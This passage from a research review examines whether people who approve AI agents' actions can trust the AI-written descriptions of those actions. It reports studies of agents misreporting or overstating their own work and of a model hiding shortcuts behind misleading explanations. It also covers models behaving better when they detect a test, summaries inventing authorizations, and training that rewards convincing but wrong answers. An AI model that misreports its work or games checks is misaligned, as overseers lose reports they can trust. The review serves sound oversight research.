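The doctors found invented content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and clinically relevant omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Because these percentages have different denominators, errors per note are easier to compare. The average note had 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omissions. Inventions were more often major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that they still made up most of the major errors. There were 286 major omissions, or roughly two for every three notes, and 84 major inventions.

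A human aide might do no better. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. The comparison is loose because the studies counted in different ways, but a ministry shouldn't assume that the descriptions it received before AI were complete.

Few other studies judge errors by their consequences. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, a review of 30 such studies found only one that analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also reports that published rates of invented content range from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

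### Newer models

Models invent less than they used to. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 machine-written statements of what research papers had contributed. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. The study also found that each model's summaries of the same paper at different lengths contradicted one another at most 0.4% of the time.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 2%, compared with 9.4% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier that afternoon the same page had given 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate, and it kept changing the figure afterwards. The newer model's rate is much lower in both versions. But its reported rate halved within hours with no change to the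 model, so the figure depends a good deal on how OpenAI counts hallucinations.

Omissions show less sign of progress. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about the records of 68 patients at Stanford, who had a median of 400 notes each. Clinicians validated a reference answer to every question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the weakest combination of model and search method found 28%. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the record.

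Claude Opus 4.7's answers were long but incomplete. Less than half of what it wrote matched the reference answers, mostly because it added true material that the question didn't require, and it still missed about a fifth of the facts. A signer might easily mistake a long, accurate description for a complete one.

The 78% is only an approximate measure of omission in descriptions. Some of the missing facts reflect differences of opinion, since the models scored better when Cahoon and colleagues allowed several reference answers based on different clinical readings. But the test was also easier than summarizing for a signer, because each question specified what the reader wanted to know. A summarizer for the ministry would have to infer that the officials needed to hear about vetoes. Stronger models released since then may include more of the facts.

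### AI systems describing their own work

A system that asks for approval is often describing its own actions or plans, whereas a summarizer usually had no part in writing the document it summarizes. Programmers now read AI agents' descriptions of their own work every day. When an AI coding agent finishes a change to a shared program, it writes a description of the change and submits both as a pull request, a proposal that a human reviewer accepts or rejects.

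In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five AI coding agents. They scored each pull request's description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 1.7% of descriptions clearly failed to match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among task types, it was highest for routine maintenance, at 4.0%.

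Two annotators then sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code poorly or only partly. Of these, 45% claimed changes the agent had not made, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholder or boilerplate text.

The 1.7% figure is probably too low. In a hand-labelled sample, the score detected only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of its warnings were false. If those proportions held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%. The score would also pass the access-list summary, because the summary mentions the right kind of file and task, and one entry in 400 would not affect whether the length looks right.

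Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. The gap is only partly reassuring, because many of the mismatches must have been easy to spot. Gong and colleagues' first piece of advice to reviewers is to check that the request changes anything at all. Requests from the agent Cursor are a better guide to omissions, because just over half of the mismatched ones understated the scope of the change. Reviewers accepted 68% of Cursor's mismatched requests and 73% of its others, a difference well within chance. Cursor had only 31 mismatched requests, so this evidence is weak.

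*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports more favourable results. It used language models to measure how closely descriptions matched code changes in meaning. On one measure, agents' descriptions scored about 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 for human programmers. But a description that covers 399 of 400 changes would score almost the same as a complete one, so a high score is weak evidence that nothing important is missing. When Gong and colleagues tried a measure of this general type, it flagged 60% of requests, and only 8% of its warnings were correct.

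Summaries can also misreport what people have permitted. When an AI agent on a long task runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary, which often no person reads. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) set up simulated office and coding tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and checked these summaries against the ledger.

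On fresh tasks, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries by two small open models contained a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported authorization. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent never renamed the folder.

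Across two sets of such cases, agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary, in 7 with the false authorization removed, and in none with the full history. Chu pooled the sets after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the effect extends to stronger models. A larger model wrote only two unsupported authorizations in 1,126 summaries, and neither led to an unauthorized action.

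These rates are probably underestimates too. A simple program chose which summaries to examine, and two AI readers judged only those. Two people who checked a sample of the same material found more unsupported statements than the AI readers did. Also, no one was trying to corrupt the summaries. Chu cites a separate red-teaming study (a test in which researchers play the attacker) where a misaligned coding agent could put made-up facts into its handoff summaries because nothing monitored them.

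For frontier models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of whether models summarise coding work honestly. Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of dishonest summaries of 4.6% on this test, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was probably built to tempt models into dishonesty, since 65% is far above any rate found in ordinary pull requests. The fall is therefore good evidence of a trend, but the rates are a poor guide to how often a signer would receive a false summary.

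The same card reviews 886 sessions of internal use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, identifies cases in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. For a signer, a guess presented as fact is as bad as a lie, because "no other permissions change" reads the same whether or not the system checked.

Progress since then has been uneven. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. It more often asserted claims it knew to be false when told to in the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. The agency that configures a summarizer writes its system prompt. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception.

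Soon after Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, an outside tester found that it had given a misleading account of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut, and at first it seemed hardly ever to cheat. When the automatic graders did report cheating, peralice, an expert who was looking for it, initially believed the model's explanations and assumed the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code by enough to change what the solution did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

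In one of these tasks, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. This is a problem for every rate in a system card. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 scored the model as treating the situation as a test, and letting this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. If models report more honestly when they detect a test, signers will see more false accounts than the cards suggest.

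### Why summaries leave things out

Limits on length force a summarizer to omit something, but instructions affect what it omits. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts that both demanded extreme brevity. The second also listed things the note must contain, such as drug allergies, quantities and any important symptom the patient did not have. With the second prompt, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from 4 to 1. Similarly, an instruction to always report changes to anyone's authority over orders might make a summary less likely to omit the access list, if someone thinks to include that instruction beforehand.

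Adding a processing step can increase errors. When Asgari and colleagues had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, major omissions rose to 47 and major inventions to 25. The model could drop facts during the added extraction step, and it could not recover them when writing from the list.

Long inputs make omissions more likely, especially if the relevant facts are far apart. The models that Cahoon and colleagues tested left out more when an answer drew on several notes from different visits. Letting a model search the records step by step did not help, and it lowered the recall of Claude Opus 4.7 by eight percentage points. Giving the model more text did not help either. Selecting passages close in meaning to the question matched or beat loading the most recent notes in bulk, and the model read 69% less. The access-list request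 poses the same difficulty if a separate document sets out the powers of group C.

A useful summary sometimes needs a fact that is not in its source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people and by five models. When only statements supported by the source counted as accurate, people scored slightly higher on four of five collections. On the fifth, which consisted of research papers rewritten for the public, all five models scored higher than the people, who had added accurate background from their own knowledge and were marked down for it. An aide who wrote "group C has no veto" from memory would also lose marks, even though that is the most useful sentence in the description. A developer who trains or selects a summarizer on such scores will get one that keeps to the text.

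Summaries of earlier steps in a task can also make an action seem approved when it wasn't. Of 42 unsupported authorizations that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person with no power to approve, such as a comment that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval. The facts were in the agent's history, but a summary that kept the remark and left out the speaker's position made an opinion look like permission.

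Even a vague sentence in the standing instructions can lead to invented restrictions in summaries. Chu's agents were first given the line "Some actions need approval." Many of them guessed during the task that an ordinary action might need approval, and the summary stated the guess as a rule. Chu replaced the line with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could make approval necessary. The share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the first set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on a second.

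Models may also favor sweeping statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions without numbers or qualifiers more highly than laypeople or scientists did. When asked about scientific reporting, ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements, while the human respondents clearly did not. This could explain part of what Peters and Chin-Yee found. It could also explain why asking for accuracy didn't help, if models treat broader sentences as more credible.

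### Training for approval

The persuasion models in the previous section assumed a writer who wants every request approved. Training could unintentionally produce such a writer. Developers commonly have people rate a language model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training also rewards answers that are convincing but wrong.

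Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, before and after RLHF. After the training, the model convinced people more often but wasn't correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. A signer with a few minutes to judge a confident piece of text is in a very similar position to those raters, although the models are now old and the experiment tested answers, not descriptions of requests.

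Later evidence suggests that other models have this problem too. Chu cites two OpenAI reports on the summaries that models write for themselves during training. Some summaries contained instructions for the next instance to follow restrictions that the model had made up. Others contained instructions to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged this second kind of instruction in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

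Those summaries weren't written for people, so an incentive to please human raters can't be the whole explanation. A model rewarded for appearing to finish a task has a similar incentive to conceal a failure whether a person or a program grades it. The grading criteria do seem to matter, since OpenAI says it lowered the rate in later training runs by improving how it grades alignment.

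## Experiments: what signers notice and what they approve

A misleading description does little harm if signers notice that it is misleading or check the original request. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people do so when an AI agent is about to act or has just acted. Participants often allowed bad requests, even when they could see exactly what the agent was about to do.

### How much the signer sees

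Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions that an AI agent proposed while handling email, shared documents or purchases. Six of the 12 broke a restriction the agent's user had set at the start, as in the invoice case.

Each volunteer used one of four displays throughout, with 20 people per display:

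- **Short description:** a brief account of the action, like an ordinary approval prompt.
- **Exact parameters:** the same, plus the parameters with which the action would run.
- **Full log:** all of this, plus the user's original restriction and every earlier step in time order.
- **Consequence statement:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, it said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It left the volunteer to judge whether this broke the restriction.

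The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests that the volunteers approved. Hossain and colleagues also counted approvals of good requests, because a display that made volunteers refuse everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero.

| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
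| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

When volunteers saw only a short description, they approved more than half of the bad requests. Showing them the full log lowered that rate by 22.5 percentage points, but it also lowered approvals of good requests by about four points. Decisions took more than twice as long with the full log, and volunteers rated the work as much more demanding.

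The fall from 43.3% to 32.5% could come from either the user's restriction or the history, since the full log added both at once. Neither of the first two displays showed the restriction, so a volunteer who saw a file going to an approved auditor could only guess whether the user would object. Ministry officials would usually know their own rules, so a short description might work somewhat better for them than it did for these volunteers.

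### Showing the exact request

One remedy for unreliable descriptions is to show signers the request itself. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding the exact parameters lowered the unsafe approval rate from 55.0% to 43.3%. A much larger drop was unlikely, because four of the six bad requests were bad only in light of earlier steps, and volunteers could not have seen that from the parameters alone.

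Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, an AI agent that asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers saw the command itself, so they did not have to rely on a summary. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked it.

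Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is probably because people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. Some of the drop may also be due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

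Anthropic published these figures to justify an upcoming change to Claude Code, which would stop asking most individual users for permission and let an automated classifier decide instead. A poor human score therefore helped the company's argument. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval, but they knew they were in a study, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognise as dangerous.

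The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that it allowed. Having both check every command would have stopped 943. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of bad commands, twice the rate for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who had exact parameters, even though the volunteers had the harder job. The most likely reason is that the testers had coding work to finish and got only one bad prompt in a whole session, while the volunteers only had to review, and half of what they reviewed was bad. An official who clears a queue of account updates between meetings is more like the testers.

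Showing signers the exact request therefore lets them check it but does not make it likely that they will. A programmer can read a command, but most officials would still need a description to learn what the access-list update did.

### Organising the evidence

A good description might help even people who already have all the evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested this by putting the same facts in the full log and the consequence statement, so that only the arrangement differed. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 bad requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement.

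Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for the kind of task, its length, the order of presentation, and differences between volunteers and between scenarios. The estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence statement, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The same is true of its effects on comprehension and on approvals of good requests. The evidence that it saves about five seconds per decision is stronger, though the interval only just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues call all these analyses exploratory because they did not preregister them.

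The statement gave no advantage when a violation depended on several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. The numbers are small, but the access-list update is a case of this kind, because its effect depends on information about group C in a separate document.

Hossain and colleagues also warn that a consequence statement is one more thing signers have to trust. A confident but incorrect one could cause the automation bias it is supposed to counter. All the statements in their user study were correct, but the monitor that would produce them in practice makes mistakes. In a separate test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, reported six as unknown and missed seven. When parts of the activity record were missing, it flagged only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A signer cannot tell from the screen that the monitor has missed something.

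As protection, Hossain and colleagues link each claim to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such links may not be enough. In each of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of an AI agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants relied on the agent's existing log, which mixes single actions with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a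 food order and believed it, but the order contained two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist showing which requirements the agent had met and which assumptions it had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap.

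Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the access-list update would look reasonable too, since renewing credentials, closing old accounts and applying a standard template are all sensible steps. One participant preferred the checklist because it was the only format that showed what the agent had failed to find. This helps reveal omissions, but only if the agent detects that something is missing.

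The third study compared the ordinary log with an improved display that combined the checklist, the log and links between them. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the improved display (77.1%). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful gain.

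The result is a little worse for a signer than it looks, because the averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers.

With the improved display, participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the improved display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Both estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

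By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. The source of the description may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues' statements were always true, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in their checklist from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Clear presentation seems to make people more confident whether or not the content is right.

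### Noticing a deception

People who check an agent's work know that it might contain errors, but *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were just trying to get something done. The 303 participants each did three tasks with an AI agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking travel. The agent misled them in every task, for example by ranking candidates unfairly or inflating a price. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

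The paper reports that 8.6% of participants perceived a problem, counting anyone who answered "Yes" or "Unsure", and that 2.7% also described correctly what had happened. Fewer than a third of those who sensed a problem could therefore say what it was. A vague suspicion might be enough for a signer to delay approval, but she would probably need to explain what was wrong to persuade a colleague to refuse as well.

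Both figures come from participants who saw only a one-time disclaimer at the start. The paper presents them as shares of participants, but they are probably shares of tasks. Across all groups, it reports a perception rate of 14.1%, yet it also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived a deception. These numbers are consistent if each participant had three chances to notice. In that case, somewhat more people noticed a deception than the headline figures suggest, though most still noticed none in three attempts.

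Stronger warnings helped, but participants still usually perceived no problem. The perception rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with a dialog that stopped participants whenever the agent's output was suspicious. An official can't count on such a dialog, because it requires a system that has already flagged the output as suspicious.

An interruption helped more when people could easily check the output. For cover letters, the perception rate rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the dialog, and for web searches from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. These figures come from few people, but the pattern makes sense, because participants could inspect a cover letter on the spot, while they had to compare travel options in detail. An access-list update would be harder to check than either.

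Warnings also falsely reassured some participants. Participants who missed the deception often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as evidence that the system was well protected. A standing notice that "AI-generated descriptions may contain errors" might reassure officials in a similar way.

About three-quarters of people said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output, but they did no better than the rest, with a perception rate of 8.3% compared with 8.2%. Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise noticed less than others. In the disclaimer group the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, but that gap could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that technical expertise did not visibly help people notice more.

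### Summaries that change the reader's decision

In the experiments so far, nobody rewrote a description to test whether that would change people's decisions. The closest tests come from online shopping. In one part of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), people read either an original product review or an AI model's summary of it. The researchers chose cases where a neutral or negative review had wrongly become positive in the summary. People chose to buy the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary and about 52% after reading the original.

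The purchase rate was 32 percentage points higher among readers of the summaries, which made them about 60% more likely to buy, not 32% as the paper's abstract states. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that these readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a buying experiment with 70 people, for which the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes. The experiment therefore shows how far a badly wrong summary can move people who see nothing else, not the effect of an average summary. The paper also found that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26% of cases, but most of those changes would have been milder than those in the experiment. The models were also small or old by current standards.

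In a preregistered experiment with 278 participants, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found that people are in a better position when they can see both the summary and the original. The researchers took real AI summaries of Amazon reviews and wrote versions with the opposite verdict. In one camera summary, for instance, they changed fast autofocus and smooth menus to slow autofocus and clunky menus. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the summary or a set of customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

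Whichever source came first had a lasting influence. Reviews could overturn an impression created by the summary, but not the other way round. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and sided with them more when the two conflicted. They often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

If approvals work the same way, a signer should look at the request before she reads the description. That is easy with a dozen customer reviews but much harder with 400 lines of codes. Wang and colleagues also found that negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones, which is mildly encouraging. If someone writes a warning into the description, it may affect the signer more than reassurance would.

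How much readers trust a summary does not show whether it is slanted. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that stressed harms with ones that stressed benefits, in an experiment with about 1,200 people. Participants found the summaries that stressed harms more useful but trusted both kinds about equally.

These experiments cover framing and false statements. None of them measured how many signers still approve when one material consequence is left out of an otherwise accurate description, which is the central question in the access-list case. Hossain and colleagues call a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries a necessary next step, which suggests that they knew of no such study in November 2026.

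The closest evidence on omission is still Skitka's flight simulator, where the students could at least check the instruments for themselves.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. One group of officials could read the summary that covers 399 of the 400 changes, a second could read a summary that also states the loss of the veto, and a third could read the incomplete summary with a link to the full request. Comparing the first two groups would show how much damage the omission does. The third would show how many people open the link and whether it helps them.

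### Rare bad requests and several signers

Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and Li and colleagues' agents misled people in every task. Few offices would keep using a system that failed that often. Suppose instead that one request in 100 is bad, and that signers who see the consequence statement approve the same shares of good and bad requests as the volunteers did. Out of 1,000 requests, they would refuse about 140 good ones and eight bad ones, so roughly 19 in 20 refusals would be mistakes.

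Officials who learned this would have good reason to refuse less often, and the unsafe approval rate would then rise. The experience of Anthropic's testers, who saw mostly harmless prompts, suggests that it might rise a long way.

Researchers use so many bad requests because studying rare ones takes a lot of participants' time. If one request in 100 were bad and each decision took 33 seconds, participants would need about 92 hours in total to make 100 decisions on bad requests. Anthropic avoided this problem by recruiting over a thousand people and showing each a single dangerous command, but this gave it only one observation per person.

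The participants were also volunteers, technology workers and paid testers, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Officials who answer for their signatures may take more care, as the military cadets did when they followed wrong AI advice less often than the public. But officials may also have less time than a volunteer who has set aside 20 minutes for the task.

Most importantly for threshold approval, the participants in all these experiments decided alone, unlike Skitka's pairs of students. The individual rates do allow a rough calculation of what three signers would do if their errors were independent:

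| Condition | Bad requests approved by one signer | Approved if 2 of 3 must agree | Approved if all 3 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence statement | 24% | 15% | 1% |
| Short description | 55% | 57% | 17% |
| Dangerous command shown to Anthropic's testers | 86% | 95% | 65% |

A 2-of-3 rule reduces unsafe approvals only if each signer refuses bad requests more often than not. With the short description, it leads to slightly more unsafe approvals than a single signer, and with signers like Anthropic's testers it leads to clearly more. Requiring all three to agree reduces unsafe approvals in every row, but it also blocks more good requests. With the consequence statement, only 63% of good requests would pass, compared with 86% for one signer.

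Real signers' errors would be correlated, especially if all three read the same description, so the true figures under either rule would probably be closer to those for one signer.

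## Field records: how approvals are given in practice

Outside the laboratory, most requests are sound, and the people who approve them have other work to do. Field records show how quickly they decide, how often they approve, and occasionally what someone later found missing from the summary they relied on. The records seldom show whether an approval was a mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad. An approver who refuses only the bad requests approves 99.9% of the total, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Careful and careless approvers can therefore both have very high approval rates.

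The most useful records come from programmers who supervise an AI agent and from judges who authorise searches and surveillance. The judges' cases don't involve AI, but they are relevant here, mainly because the party that wants the action also writes the account of it.

### Permission prompts and plans

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97% of these prompts. The agent can also present a plan of what it intends to do. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 39% of these plans, which is 13 times the rate for single actions.

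Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Safe commands could account for nearly the whole figure, since a user who blocked only dangerous commands would rarely block anything. Many commands also carry out a plan the user has just approved, so the user has little reason to object.

Few people would keep using an agent if 39% of its plans were dangerous, so most plan rejections must have some other cause, such as the user wanting a smaller change or a different approach. Users are more likely to ask for such changes when reviewing a plan, because with a command they usually have to decide only whether it should run.

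Attention may also explain part of the gap. Plans are written in ordinary language and appear occasionally, whereas Anthropic says permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Its paid testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which fits the idea that people read rare requests more carefully.

Separating these explanations would require data on why users reject plans, whether they reject fewer late in a session, and how they treat long or unusual commands. Anthropic's figures don't include this. Users' wish for changes probably explains most of the gap, but this is a guess.

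Users who approve commands with little scrutiny do push back when the AI system writes a plan they can read and edit. This is mildly encouraging for human approval, but it is weak evidence that they would notice an omission. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, without having discovered anything the plan left out.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remain after users have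 exempted the actions they were tired of approving. The equivalent in the ministry would be a standing order that access-list updates need no signature.

More experienced users seem to approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a second-hand summary of an Anthropic usage study, puts automatic approval at about 20% for new users and over 40% for those with 750 or more sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to 9%. Watching and stepping in can work well when a programmer can undo the damage, but it is much less useful to an official whose signature immediately removes a commander's veto.

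Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% for sessions under the automatic classifier.

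These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often approvals go wrong in general. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. A broad rule could have let some harmful actions run without a prompt, so a person may not have approved every one. But the figures suggest that manual approval lets some serious harm through in real work, which the approval rate alone could not establish.

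### Search warrants in Utah

A judge who considers a search warrant is in much the same position as a signer. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit. The judge reads it and decides whether there is probable cause, roughly, a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The target of the search almost never knows about the application and so can't contest it.

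In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers filed through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. The applications went to 119 judges, and the system recorded to the second when a judge opened and decided each one. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and over 98% eventually. The table gives their review times in minutes and seconds.

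| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

The means leave out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, presumably because judges opened the applications and forgot them. Even the medians probably overstate the time judges spent reading, because the clock also ran while they edited and issued the warrant.

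Judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one. If they were checking each legal requirement in turn, denials should be quicker, since one unmet requirement is enough to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A description that omits the veto would look normal, so an approver with the same habit would probably pass it quickly.

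The length of an affidavit was almost uncorrelated with how long a judge spent on it (the correlation was 0.069). For the 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, the median affidavit had 1,008 words and the median review took 43 seconds. That is about 1,400 words a minute, while adults typically read non-fiction at about 238. A judge who skipped to the facts would have had about 438 words to read, which is possible at skimming speed. That explanation does not fit one application to enter a home at night without knocking, which a judge approved in 46 seconds although it contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument.

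#### What the judge sees

The officer chooses a template, which supplies the standard wording, then adds the circumstances, the facts, the people and places to search, and an account of the officer's qualifications, which the system's users call the "hero statement". The judge sees this document below a bar of basic information, such as the warrant type and the officer's name. In some districts a prosecutor commonly reads the application first, but nobody represents the person the police want to search.

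If the judge approves, the system fills in most of the warrant from the officer's text. In one case an officer entered a rose gold iPhone in the field meant for the place to be searched, and the judge approved the application in 39 seconds. The warrant named no owner, so on its face it covered any iPhone that fitted the description. The error was probably harmless. Binding would not have caught it, because the warrant matched what the judge had approved.

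De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants in full and found several with thin justifications. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat and asked for DNA from two people without explaining how the DNA would bear on the case. A careful judge could have noticed the missing explanation from the affidavit. But the researchers, like the judge, had only the officer's account, so they couldn't measure how often officers left out something that would have changed the decision.

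#### Fast or careless?

High approval rates might simply mean that officers send in good applications. Officers have reason to, because a refusal wastes their time and a court may later throw out evidence from a bad warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that good applications may explain much of their result, and acknowledge that they don't know how many applications should have passed or how long a proper review takes.

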